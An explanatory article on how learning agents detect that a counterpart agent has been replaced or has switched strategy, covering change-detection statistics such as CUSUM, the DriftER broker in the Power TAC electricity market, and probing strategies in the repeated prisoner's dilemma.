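# Detecting when other AI agents have been updated or have changed strategy

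## Why a changed counterpart looks like a changed world

AI agents that interact repeatedly learn how the others behave and choose their own actions accordingly. What they have learned becomes outdated when an agent's owner retrains it, replaces it or rewrites its instructions, or when the agent changes strategy on its own. The others are often not told, so they have to detect the change from behaviour alone. This problem has roots in game theory, machine learning and the statistics of industrial quality control.

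A purchasing agent places many small orders for the same machine part with one supplier, whose own AI agent accepts or refuses each offer. The part is worth €100 to the buyer. The purchasing agent has learnt that the supplier's agent accepts 80% of offers at €80 and 50% of offers at €70. An €80 offer therefore earns 0.8 × €20 = €16 on average and a €70 offer earns 0.5 × €30 = €15, so the purchasing agent offers €80. The supplier then replaces its agent with one built on a different language model, without notifying the purchasing agent. The new agent accepts only 60% of offers at €80, but still accepts 50% at €70. The usual €80 offer now earns €12 on average, while a €70 offer would still earn €15.

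Firms already delegate this sort of bargaining. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). The paper also reports 9,840 simulated negotiations between language-model agents, in which the choice of model mattered a good deal. When leading models from different providers bargained with each other, Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% of the gains from trade as seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27%. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) kept the buyer's model fixed (the old GPT-3.5) and varied the seller's, which produced a gap of 14.9% between the largest and smallest average discounts. Varying the buyer's model against a fixed seller changed the discount by only 2.6%. Neither study swapped a model partway through a trading relationship,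 so these figures indicate how large a change a buyer might face, but not whether the buyer would notice it.

A counterpart is another agent, friendly or hostile, that an agent interacts with but whose inner workings it cannot inspect. The counterpart's policy, or strategy, is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) represents a policy as a mapping from situations to the probability of each action, and "accept 80% of offers at €80" is one entry in such a mapping. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given policy of the counterpart. Here, the best response is to offer €80 before the replacement and €70 after it.

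A counterpart is stationary while its policy stays fixed, even if its actions vary. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, is stationary because its rule depends only on past actions and not on the date. Likewise, a supplier's agent that starts refusing offers after a late payment may be following the same rule as before. An abrupt change in the policy itself is called a switch, and a gradual one is called drift. A silent update alters a running system's behaviour without its operator telling those who deal with it. This can happen with hosted language models that keep the same name.

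### What one agent faces

The standard model of several agents acting over time in one environment is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a transition function, and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. With two agents, the transition function P(s′|s,a,b) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the present state is s, the agent takes action a and its counterpart takes action b.

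The agent controls a and has no say over b. In state s the counterpart picks b with probability π(b|s), where π is its policy. (If the counterpart answers an offer already on the table, the offer belongs to the state it responds to.) So the probability that matters to the agent is an average over everything the counterpart might do:

P′(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b)

The expected reward averages in the same way:

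R′(s,a) = Σ_b π(b|s) R(s,a,b)

P′ and R′ define an ordinary single-agent decision problem in which the counterpart is part of the environment. As long as π stays fixed, so does P′, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) notes that learning methods built for one agent then suffice. When π changes, P′ changes too, even though P has not. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) traces the difficulty of learning among other learners to this effect. Most single-agent methods assume fixed transitions and rewards, and they may adapt slowly when that assumption fails. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives from the same model that an agent's reward can fall even when neither the agent nor the environment has changed.

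The formula also explains why the agent may be unable to tell what happened. P′ is a sum of products, and a change in either factor can produce the same result. Suppose the purchasing agent observes only whether parts arrive. The supplier's agent confirms 80% of orders, and 90% of confirmed orders arrive, so parts arrive 72% of the time. If a new supplier's agent confirms only 60%, arrivals fall to 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. If the supplier's agent stays the same but a bad carrier cuts the share of confirmed orders that arrive to 67.5%, arrivals fall to 0.8 × 0.675 = 54%. The arrival statistics are the same in both cases, so no method that uses arrivals alone can tell them apart, however long the record. Agents designed to learn without observing one another's actions have the same problem. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that they can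 only attribute a changed reward to randomness in the environment.

An agent that observes b can estimate the two factors of the product separately. A fall in confirmations from 80% to 60% suggests that the supplier's agent has changed, while steady confirmations with fewer arrivals suggest that the carrier has. The agent can then keep what it has learnt about P, re-estimate π from recent confirmations and recompute P′ from the formula, instead of relearning every consequence by trial and error. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues rank situations by how much an agent can observe: only its own rewards, the counterpart's actions too, the counterpart's payoffs as well, or the full reward function in advance. Most of the algorithms they survey assume that the agent can see at least the counterpart's actions.

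An agent sees how its counterpart responds only in situations that arise. If a supplier's new agent differs from the old one only in how it treats offers of €60, and the buyer never offers €60, the records before and after the replacement will match. To find changes that ordinary play does not reveal, an agent has to probe, usually at some loss to itself, by choosing an action that will bring out how the counterpart now behaves.

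### Why a counterpart changes

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues separate a counterpart's policy from the process that generates it, a function τ that takes the history of observations and returns a policy. The policy can change because an operator replaces τ, or because the same τ returns a different policy as the history grows. This gives four causes of change, two of each kind.

Replacing or retraining the counterpart replaces the old τ with a new one. The agent may then find that whatever it knew about its counterpart is worthless, and it has no particular reason to expect the old behaviour to return.

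New instructions or tools can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the prompt gave each agent a number for its patience, which set how much of a deal's value it should count as lost with each further round. The experimental design explained part of the variation in how the gains were split, and these patience settings accounted for 90% of that part. Both sides knew both numbers, but if a supplier quietly edited its agent's prompt, the buyer would not know the new number. The available channel also mattered. When two copies of GPT-5-mini bargained, allowing only numerical offers and no conversation raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3%.

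A counterpart that learns from the interaction can change without anyone intervening. Papoudakis and colleagues give the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors, in which one player comes to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors more often, the first reacts to the scissors, and the cycle continues indefinitely. Much of this change is drift, since many learning rules adjust the policy in small steps. Unlike other kinds of change, it is partly caused by the agent, whose behaviour is the counterpart's training data. The agent can therefore influence how the counterpart changes next by behaving differently.

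Finally, in a planned switch, the agent itself stays the same but changes its policy. Robot football teams switch between prepared behaviours as the match requires, and poachers and illegal fishers vary their methods so that guards can't predict them. To the other side, a planned switch can look just like a replacement. But the old behaviour may well return, so an agent that discards its old model after every switch will have to relearn behaviour it has already seen.

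### Five families of response

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the ways of coping with a changing counterpart into five families:

1. Ignore. The agent treats the counterpart as stationary, as in fictitious play, a method from 1951 that counts the counterpart's past actions and takes the frequencies as its permanent policy.
2. Forget. The agent keeps updating on recent observations and lets older ones lose their weight, with no attempt to decide whether anything has changed.
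3. Respond to target opponents. The agent prepares for a definite kind of counterpart, for instance one that moves at random among a few known strategies, or one that always tries to do it the most harm.
4. Learn opponent models. The agent builds a model of the counterpart's current policy, plans against it, and revises or swaps the model when the counterpart changes, which it assumes to happen seldom.
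5. Theory of mind. The agent reasons about a counterpart that is itself reasoning about the agent, and responds to the policy this reasoning would produce.

The order reflects how complex each family's assumptions are, not how well it performs. Each family fails when its assumptions are wrong. For example, an agent prepared for three known strategies will respond poorly to a fourth. Recursive reasoning needs a starting list of simple strategies and can require a lot of computation. Assuming that the counterpart is out to do harm leads to the minimax policy, which secures the best result the agent can guarantee itself whatever the counterpart does. This is the textbook example of a fallback policy, which limits losses while the counterpart's behaviour is uncertain.

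Forgetting older offers, which seems the simplest remedy, makes estimates less reliable. If the purchasing agent estimates the acceptance rate at €80 from only its last 50 offers, and the true rate is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of almost six percentage points. The lower offer becomes the better one when the rate drops below 75%, and an estimate from 50 offers will fall below that threshold about one time in five even if the counterpart has not changed. A long memory avoids such mistakes, but it leaves the purchasing agent relying on data about the supplier's old agent long after that agent has gone. The solution is to keep the long memory and monitor separately for the moment when it stops applying.

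### How fast a change can be found

A change detector is a rule that raises an alarm when incoming observations no longer fit the earlier behaviour. It can fail by raising a false alarm when nothing has changed, or by raising the alarm late. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Making the detector more sensitive shortens this delay but causes more false alarms.

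The classic detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe how it works. For each observation x, the detector computes the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the probability of x under the new behaviour divided by its probability under the old:

ℓ(x) = ln [ new(x) / old(x) ]

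The ratio is positive when the observation fits the new behaviour better and negative when it fits the old one better. CUSUM adds the ratios up, resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h:

W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ℓ(x_n)), with an alarm when W_n ≥ h

For the supplier's agent, whose acceptance rate falls from 80% to 60%, each refusal adds ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 to the sum and each acceptance subtracts 0.29. At the old rate, the sum loses 0.09 per offer on average, so the reset keeps it near zero. At the new rate, it gains 0.105 per offer on average. Without the reset, 10,000 normal offers would leave the sum at about −920, and after a change it would take almost 9,000 offers to return to zero.

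The average gain per observation after the change has a name of its own, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old. It measures how easily data tell the two apart:

D(new‖old) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

As a rule of thumb, the mean time to a false alarm is at least about e^h, and the mean delay in detecting a change is about h divided by D. To keep false alarms to at most one per 10,000 offers, the purchasing agent sets h to ln(10,000), about 9.2, which makes the mean delay 9.2/0.105, or about 88 offers. A run of fourteen straight refusals would set off the alarm sooner. Over 88 offers, the agent earns €3 less per offer than it would with its new best response, a total loss of €264. Reducing false alarms to one per 100,000 offers adds only 22 offers to the delay.

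When false alarms must be rare, h/D is close to the shortest average delay that any detector can achieve, by a theorem that Xie and colleagues attribute to Gary Lorden. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains why: each observation after the change adds D units of evidence on average, and a detector allowed one false alarm in γ observations needs ln γ units before it can signal a change.

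By the same calculation, detection takes longer when the purchasing agent can't see the counterpart's actions. If it observes only arrivals, which fall from 72% to 54%, the divergence drops to 0.073 and the delay rises from 88 orders to about 126, after which the agent still knows only that something has changed.

Small changes are far harder. For a fall in acceptance from 80% to 79%, D is about 0.0003, and with h at 9.2 the rule of thumb gives a delay of about 30,000 offers. That is three times the intended gap between false alarms, and it is tempting to conclude that the detector is useless at this setting. The comparison misleads, because e^h is only a lower limit on the gap. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove sharper formulas for very small changes:

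mean gap between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D(old‖new)

mean delay ≈ (e^(−h) + h − 1) / D(new‖old)

With h at 9.2, these give a detection delay of about 27,000 offers and a gap between false alarms of about 33 million, far longer than the 10,000 the buyer wanted. Lowering h to about 1.8 brings the gap down to 10,000 offers and the delay to about 3,000. But any single alarm is then weak evidence of a change, because one arrives after 10,000 offers on average even if nothing has changed, compared with 3,000 if something has.

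Missing a small change hardly matters in the purchasing example. At an acceptance rate of 79%, the €80 offer still earns €15.80 on average, against €15 for the lower offer, so the agent would make the same offer even if it detected the change. Many small changes in a row are the danger. A detector that keeps updating its baseline could miss a fall in a supplier's agent's acceptance rate from 80% to 60% if it happened one point at a time, because no single step would be large enough to detect.

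A hostile counterpart can do this on purpose. Ramtin and colleagues study an adversary that knows how many false alarms the detector tolerates and sizes its change accordingly. They call the adversary covert when even the shortest possible detection delay is of the same order as the time between false alarms. Making a detector allow ten times fewer false alarms only slightly increases the delay for an ordinary change of fixed size, but increases it tenfold against a covert adversary. They also measure the total damage before the alarm as the delay multiplied by a quantity that rises with the size of the change. For a broad class of such measures, the damage is greatest at the boundary between detectable and covert changes, so a counterpart that gains from going unnoticed does better with a modest change than with a large one.

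Another weakness of CUSUM is that someone must specify the new behaviour in advance. This matters particularly for agents, because a buyer whose counterpart is replaced overnight won't know what to specify. The detector in the example compares an acceptance rate of 80% with one of 60%, and its sum drifts upwards only if the true rate falls below about 71%. If the rate falls to 75%, the sum still drifts down and the detector will seldom raise an alarm. If the rate rises to 95%, the buyer could try paying less, but the sum moves towards zero even faster.

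Xie and colleagues describe several methods that work when the new behaviour is not known in advance. The generalised likelihood ratio method tests the data against every candidate for the new behaviour and uses the one that fits best. The mixture method takes a weighted average over the candidates. Both usually have to return to past data at each step, whereas CUSUM needs only its current sum. Practical versions of the likelihood ratio method limit how far back they go. A moving average that gives recent observations more weight needs no description of the new behaviour. With any of these methods, the detector should compare the counterpart's actions with what its old policy would have done in the same situation, because a supplier's agent that has not changed will refuse more often when a buyer starts making lower offers.

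Often an agent can detect changes only from its rewards, which are a poor substitute for better evidence when it is available. In single-agent decision problems, according to *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), rewards help detection only if they have changed and the transitions have not. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested detection from rewards with two cooperating agents, one of which tells the other where to go. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, they changed which destination earned the reward. A statistical test on the raw rewards detected the change in one run out of three, 18,424 episodes late. The same test on a short moving average detected it after 104 episodes on average, but had already raised about 298 false alarms, one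 every 67 episodes. Their own method, which applies the test to how sharply the moving average fluctuates, took 251 episodes and raised about 11 false alarms beforehand.

These are averages over three runs, and the delays varied widely between runs. The experimenters also changed the task and did not change how the agents learned, so the numbers do not directly measure how well rewards reveal a changed partner. However, both agents were still learning when the false alarms came, so each had a partner whose policy was in fact drifting.

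## A rival broker changes strategy in a simulated electricity market

The Power Trading Agent Competition, or Power TAC, is a tournament for software that trades electricity. Each research team enters a broker, which buys power on a wholesale market and sells it to simulated households and businesses. *The 2014 Power Trading Agent Competition* (Ketter, Collins and colleagues, 2014) sets out the rules. A game lasts about 1,440 timeslots of one simulated hour each, or 60 days, and takes about two hours of real time. The broker with the highest bank balance at the end wins.

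The wholesale market runs 24 auctions at a time, one for each of the next 24 hours, so a broker gets 24 chances to buy power for any given hour. In each bid, the broker specifies an amount and a limit price, the most it will pay. According to Power TAC's *Wholesale Market*, all successful bids in an auction trade at a single clearing price, midway between the last accepted offer to buy and the last accepted offer to sell. A broker that buys too little has to make up the shortfall in a separate balancing market, where power usually costs much more. After each auction, brokers learn the clearing price, the total quantity traded and the unfilled orders, but not one another's successful bids.

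### Why the 2013 champion adapted slowly

TacTex'13, a broker from the University of Texas at Austin, won the 2013 competition. Urieli and Stone (2014), in *TacTex’13*, report that it won all six of its two-broker games and 15 of the 16 four-broker games it completed, though it lost money in the games with seven brokers. It treats the purchase of power for a given hour as a Markov decision process, a model of a single decision-maker in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. Here the state s is the number of auctions left before delivery, and the action is a limit price q. A successful bid ends the process, while a failed one leaves s − 1 auctions. The lowest expected cost of a unit of power is then:

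V(0) = balancing price

V(s) = min over q of [ p(s,q) × q + (1 − p(s,q)) × V(s−1) ]

Rival brokers enter the model only through p(s,q), the probability that a bid succeeds. This probability corresponds to P′ in the Markov game described earlier, with the rivals treated as part of the environment. TacTex estimates p(s,q) as the share of all the power traded so far, with s auctions left, that cleared below q. It solves the model again in every timeslot. Because it uses every past trade, it can start bidding sensibly after only six timeslots. But it is slow to detect a change because trades from the start of the game count as much as the latest ones.

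Suppose a rival bids €20 per megawatt-hour for 100 timeslots and all power clears below €25, so a €25 bid always succeeds. Suppose the rival then raises its bid to €34, after which a €25 bid always fails. If every timeslot trades the same amount of power, TacTex's estimate of the chance that €25 succeeds is 100/(100 + k) after k more timeslots. The estimate is still 80% after 25 timeslots and 50% after 100. If a €35 bid is sure to succeed and balancing power costs €60, then in the last auction before delivery, TacTex's estimate gives the €25 bid a lower expected cost until it falls to about 71%, after 40 timeslots.

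Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2015) say in *Bidding in Non-Stationary Energy Markets* that the 2014 champion, AgentUDE, could not compete efficiently against rivals that switched strategies either. How much an agent loses by failing to adapt depends on the game, and DiGiovanni (2021) notes that in some games the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### How DriftER detects a switch

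Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, kept TacTex's model of the wholesale market and added a change detector. The result is DriftER, a name built from "drift" and "error rate". It works in a loop:

1. Explore. The broker bids at random for a fixed number of timeslots, 25 in the experiments.
2. Learn. From the trades in those timeslots, it estimates the chance that each limit price succeeds.
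3. Respond. It solves the Markov decision process and bids accordingly, which is its best response if the model is right. It still probes now and then with a random bid.
4. Check. In each timeslot it predicts which of its bids will succeed, then compares the predictions with the results.
5. Restart. If the error rate keeps rising, it throws the model away and goes back to exploring.

An error rate based on a handful of predictions is unreliable, so DriftER tracks an upper limit on the error rate instead. In Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents*, this is the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. After i predictions, of which a share e were wrong, the limit is:

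U = [ e + z²/(2i) + z √( e(1 − e)/i + z²/(4i²) ) ] / (1 + z²/i), with z = 1.96

If the model stays equally accurate, the limit falls as predictions accumulate: two errors in 10 predictions give a limit of 51%, while 20 errors in 100 give 29%. DriftER declares a switch when the limit has risen n times in a row. The Power TAC version requires only that it rise in at least m of the last n timeslots. Both rules are meant to ignore occasional surprises from a rival that makes mistakes or experiments.

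The 2017 paper gives a theorem for the stricter rule. It assumes that the rival does not switch while DriftER is learning, and that in any one step the rival explores or makes a mistake with probability at most ε. With n on the order of log δ / log ε, DriftER detects a switch with probability 1 − δ. In the simplest case, DriftER makes one prediction per step. Each wrong prediction raises the limit and each correct one lowers it, so n rises in a row mean n wrong predictions in a row. If the model is otherwise correct and mistakes are independent, an unchanged rival produces such a run with probability at most ε^n. Setting ε^n equal to δ gives the formula. If the rival errs 10% of the time and δ is 0.1%, n is 3.

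This calculation limits the chance that a particular run of errors is a coincidence, but a long game offers many chances for one. With these numbers, a false alarm would still occur about every 1,110 steps, or roughly once per full Power TAC game. The formula also doesn't give the delay before a real switch produces three errors in a row. That delay averages 14 steps if the switch makes half of all predictions wrong, but 155 steps if it only raises the error rate from 10% to 20%. CUSUM would add up the evidence from scattered errors, whereas DriftER's count restarts after each correct prediction. DriftER's advantage is that nobody has to specify the rival's new behaviour in advance.

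### Comparing two models instead

An earlier method, MDP-CL (Markov decision process, continuous learning), checks for changes in the model itself. *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. The agent plays at random for w rounds and builds a model by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. It then plays the best response to this model while building a second model from later play. Every w rounds it compares the two, and if they differ by more than a threshold κ, it discards both and starts again.

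The window length w is hard to choose because a short window gives noisy models and a long one delays the comparison. The right threshold depends on w, and the best values of both depend on the game and the rival. The DriftER paper argues that an agent can find the best w only after the game is over. DriftER avoids the wait between comparisons by checking its predictions at every step, but it still requires choosing m, n and the length of the learning phase.

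### The experiments

The Power TAC tests used one rival, a broker whose limit price switched from 20 to 34 at timeslot 100. The learning broker could bid 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35, so three of its five prices beat the rival before the switch and only 35 did afterwards. Each broker wanted 20 megawatt-hours per timeslot, more than the generators supplied, so one broker's gain was largely the other's loss. The learners did not know when the switch would come. They had six auctions for each delivery hour instead of 24, and the games lasted only 200 or 250 timeslots.

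The length of the learning phase came from a preliminary test against a rival that never switched strategy. TacTex's wholesale model predicted 55% of outcomes correctly after 5 timeslots of learning and 68% after 25, with no further gain at 35 or 45. So about a third of its predictions were wrong even when the rival had not changed, much more than the theorem's small ε allows. If these errors were independent, a detector triggered by three in a row would raise a false alarm about once every 43 predictions.

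The table shows the main results, with profits in thousands of euros. TacTex here refers only to the champion's wholesale strategy, and all three learners offered their customers the same simple tariff.

| | TacTex | MDP-CL | DriftER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean detection delay, in timeslots | no detector | 85.0 | 33.2 |
| Correct predictions | – | 57.6% | 67.6% |
| Profit of learner / rival, fixed prices | 219.0 / 228.7 | 261.3 / 253.5 | 253.0 / 228.7 |
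| Profit of learner / rival, noisy prices | 198.0 / 197.6 | 260.1 / 305.6 | 255.9 / 229.0 |

DriftER detected the switch an average of 52 timeslots sooner than MDP-CL over ten games, a difference almost three times its standard error. DriftER's delays also varied less, with a standard deviation of 14 timeslots against 55 for MDP-CL. MDP-CL compared its models every 25 timeslots, so its mean delay of 85 timeslots means it needed more than three comparisons on average to detect the switch, even though the experimenters had picked the threshold that gave the best accuracy. DriftER also traded about 50% more power than MDP-CL. TacTex's error rate rose after the switch, and the rival kept gaining trade at its expense for the rest of the game.

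The value of the early detection is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, DriftER earned better profits, but in the paper's own figures MDP-CL earned slightly more in both tests, by about €8,000 and €4,000. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between games, where standard deviations ran from about €39,000 to €75,000. DriftER looks better when measured by its lead over the rival. With fixed prices, DriftER finished €24,000 ahead and MDP-CL €8,000 ahead. When the rival's prices varied at random around 20 and then 34, DriftER finished €27,000 ahead and MDP-CL €45,000 behind. The lead is arguably the better measure, since Power TAC ranks brokers by their profits relative to the others. But its size is uncertain, because Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, in the shorter account of the same work, put it at €80,000 and also say that TacTex and DriftER ended with similar profits.

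The paper reports no false-alarm rate. This is a more serious gap because an oversensitive detector would also have short delays. Each false alarm would make DriftER discard a working model and bid randomly for 25 timeslots.

### What a rising error rate leaves open

DriftER explicitly requires the rival to keep the same strategy during the learning phase. If the rival switches partway through, the model blends two strategies and fits neither. The resulting errors will probably trigger another alarm and another round of random bidding. On the averages above, DriftER needs 33 timeslots to detect a switch and 25 to learn the new strategy, or 58 in all, so a rival that switched every 50 timeslots would usually switch again before DriftER had learned its current strategy.

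The rival in these tests switched strategy once, regardless of what the learner did. But the Power TAC paper acknowledges, in its description of MDP-CL, that a rival may react when an agent stops exploring and starts to play its best response. The agent would then cause the rival to change strategy just as the new model went into use.

DriftER also keeps no record of the rival's past strategies, which the rival might use again. Its designers hope to use old models to speed up new learning in future work. *Opponent Modeling against Non-stationary Strategies* (Hernandez-Leal, 2015) describes an extension of MDP-CL that keeps old models in case the rival reuses a strategy. None of the Power TAC tests included a return to the earlier price, so they don't measure how much DriftER loses by not keeping old models.

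Finally, an alarm does not identify what changed. Like the purchasing agent that saw only arrivals, DriftER detects only a combined effect. A bid of 25 can start to fail because cold weather has raised demand or because a rival has raised its price. Generators' offers can change too, and the simulator includes an extra wholesale buyer that bids at random prices. DriftER partly addresses this problem by requiring a sustained rise in errors, and its tests included a rival with noisy prices and kept the simulator's usual generators and random buyer. But the rival's switch was the only lasting change in those tests. No test kept the rival fixed while changing the customers or the market, so the results don't show how often DriftER would mistake such a change for a change in the rival's strategy.

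The cause of a price rise hardly matters for the next bid. If the broker can no longer buy power at 25 but can at 35, it should bid 35 whether a cold spell or a rival raised the price. The cause matters more when the broker decides what to do with its old model, because a cold spell will end, while a rival may keep its new strategy for the rest of the game.

Power TAC brokers also receive evidence of a rival's switch that DriftER's error test does not use. According to Ketter and colleagues, every broker sees the prices and quantities of all unfilled orders. In the experiment, the two brokers together wanted far more power than the generators supplied, so part of the rival's demand must have gone unfilled at its own limit price. The public list should therefore have shown bids at 20 before the switch and bids at 34 soon after it. A broker that read the list might have spotted the change within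 a few timeslots instead of 33. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) similarly detects switches from a rival's observed actions alone. However, the list does not name the bidders, so in a seven-broker game it could show that some broker had started bidding 34 but not which one.

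## Hidden and deceptive switches in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

DriftER could detect its rival's switch because bids that used to succeed began to fail. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a counterpart can change its strategy without making any prediction fail. In each round, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but players who meet repeatedly can do better by sustaining cooperation.

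### Changes that leave no trace

Three well-known strategies begin by cooperating. Always-cooperate cooperates in every round. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift, or Pavlov, repeats its own last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0.

An agent that always cooperates will see all three cooperate in every round, so the record looks the same if its counterpart switches from one to another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old behaviour and the new is zero, and a change detector gains no evidence of the switch however long it runs.

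The switch can still matter, because the best responses differ:

- Against always-cooperate, defecting earns 5 points in every round.
- Against tit-for-tat, cooperating earns 3 points a round. Constant defection earns only 1 after the first round, and alternating between the two moves averages 2.5.
- Against win-stay-lose-shift, cooperating earns 3 points a round. Constant defection earns 5 and 1 in turn, which also averages 3.

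An agent that keeps cooperating therefore misses out on 2 points a round if its opponent switches from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate, but loses nothing by it if the opponent switches to win-stay-lose-shift.

Agents that defect can also miss a switch. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe an agent that has learnt to defect against a counterpart that always defects. If the counterpart then adopts tit-for-tat, it still defects, because it copies the agent's defections. The agent sees no change and keeps earning 1 point a round when it could earn 3. The agent's own policy keeps it out of the situations where the new strategy would behave differently, an effect called shadowing.

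### What a probe costs and when it pays

An agent can tell the three cooperative strategies apart by defecting once and then returning to cooperation. The table shows the counterpart's move in each round and the points the agent earns.

| Agent's move | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: defect | cooperates, 5 | cooperates, 5 | cooperates, 5 |
| Round 2: cooperate | cooperates, 3 | defects, 0 | defects, 0 |
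| Round 3: cooperate | cooperates, 3 | cooperates, 3 | defects, 0 |

Tit-for-tat retaliates once and then forgives. Win-stay-lose-shift earns nothing in round 1, so it switches to defection. Defection earns it 5 in round 2, so it keeps defecting as long as the agent cooperates. To restore cooperation, the agent has to defect once more, in round 4. Both players then earn 1, and win-stay-lose-shift switches back to cooperation.

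Against tit-for-tat, the agent earns 5 points over the first two rounds instead of 6, so it loses 1 point by probing. Against win-stay-lose-shift, it earns 5 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 6 points over four rounds instead of 12, a loss of 6. Against always-cooperate, it gains 2 points by probing.

Defecting twice before returning to cooperation also separates the three strategies by round 3, with a smaller worst-case loss. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates again after the second defection, so the agent earns 5 + 1 = 6 points over two rounds and loses nothing by probing. Tit-for-tat retaliates twice, so the agent loses 3 points.

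A change is worth probing for only if it alters the best response and the new response gains more than the probe loses. Suppose 50 rounds remain and the counterpart has either kept to tit-for-tat or switched to always-cooperate. If it has switched, defecting once and then cooperating gains 2 points immediately and shows the agent that it can gain 2 more in each of the last 48 rounds by defecting, for 98 points in all. If it has not switched, the probe loses 1 point. The probe therefore gains points on average if the chance of a switch is above about 1%. If the alternative to always-cooperate is win-stay-lose-shift, the threshold rises to about 6%. If the only candidates are tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, the agent shouldn't give up any points to tell them apart, because it would go on cooperating in either case.

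These calculations leave out counterparts that treat a probe as a betrayal. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. It also looks like always-cooperate until someone defects against it. With 50 rounds left, the agent would lose almost 100 points by probing grim trigger once, about as much as it would gain by discovering always-cooperate. So probing is worthwhile only if the counterpart is more likely to be playing always-cooperate than grim trigger.

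Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example in which the agent cannot avoid this risk. The agent and its partner each earn 2 points a round if they choose the same one of two options and nothing if they choose differently. The partner also has a safe third option, which earns each of them 1 point. The partner starts with one of the first two options and switches permanently to the safe one if the agent ever chooses differently. The agent doesn't know which option to match, so it can do no better than choose its first move at random, which earns 1.5 points a round on average instead of 2. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such unforgiving strategies may seem unrealistic among cooperating agents, but they find it reasonable to expect an agent to adopt a safe strategy when its partner does something unexpected.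 An agent that probes its partner can therefore trigger a fallback that lowers its own later earnings.

### Probing on a schedule

Shadowing arises because many learning methods explore less as they become more confident. Drift exploration means continuing to try actions that seem worse, in case the counterpart has changed. The simplest version makes a small share of moves at random. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploration Strategy Facing Non-Stationary Agents*, warn that this random exploration can itself provoke a harmful change of strategy.

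R-max#, the algorithm they propose, chooses its probes more deliberately. It builds on an older method, R-max, which keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the situation is the pair of moves in the last round. Until R-max has tried an action m times in a situation, it assumes that the action earns the highest possible reward, so its plans lead it towards whatever it has not tested. After m trials, it uses the average result and stops updating the estimate. R-max# deletes any estimate that has gone τ rounds without an update and assumes the highest reward again.

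If a counterpart has secretly switched from always-defect to tit-for-tat, this expiry eventually makes the agent cooperate. The agent earns nothing in that round, but tit-for-tat cooperates in the next, which always-defect would never do. The agent can then learn the new strategy and return to cooperation.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues prove that, with τ set suitably, R-max# comes within 2ε of the best possible average reward against the new strategy, with probability at least 1 − δ. The time it needs is on the order of:

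(m |S| |A| T / ε) × log(|S| |A| / δ)

Here |S| is the number of situations, |A| the number of actions and T the number of rounds over which the agent plans. In the proof, m must also grow as 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies the time by about eight.

The guarantee assumes that the counterpart keeps each strategy for at least 2τ rounds and that the agent can test every action in every situation. The second assumption fails in the example that motivates the algorithm, because an agent facing always-defect can never reach a situation where its counterpart has just cooperated. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may not hold in some domains.

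In the main experiment, the counterpart switched at random among tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and always-defect during 1,000-round games. A lone defector earned 4 points instead of 5. The table gives the average points per round for two of the switching rates, with each method at its best settings. MDP-CL, from the electricity experiments, compares an old model with a new one, and R-max# CL combines that comparison with R-max#.

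| Method | Probes after learning | 1% chance of a switch per round | 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect response to every switch | – | 2.331 | 2.323 |
| R-max# CL | yes | 2.086 | 2.051 |
| MDP-CL with random probes | yes | 2.046 | 1.944 |
| MDP-CL | no | 1.841 | 1.696 |
| R-max# | yes | 1.725 | 1.691 |

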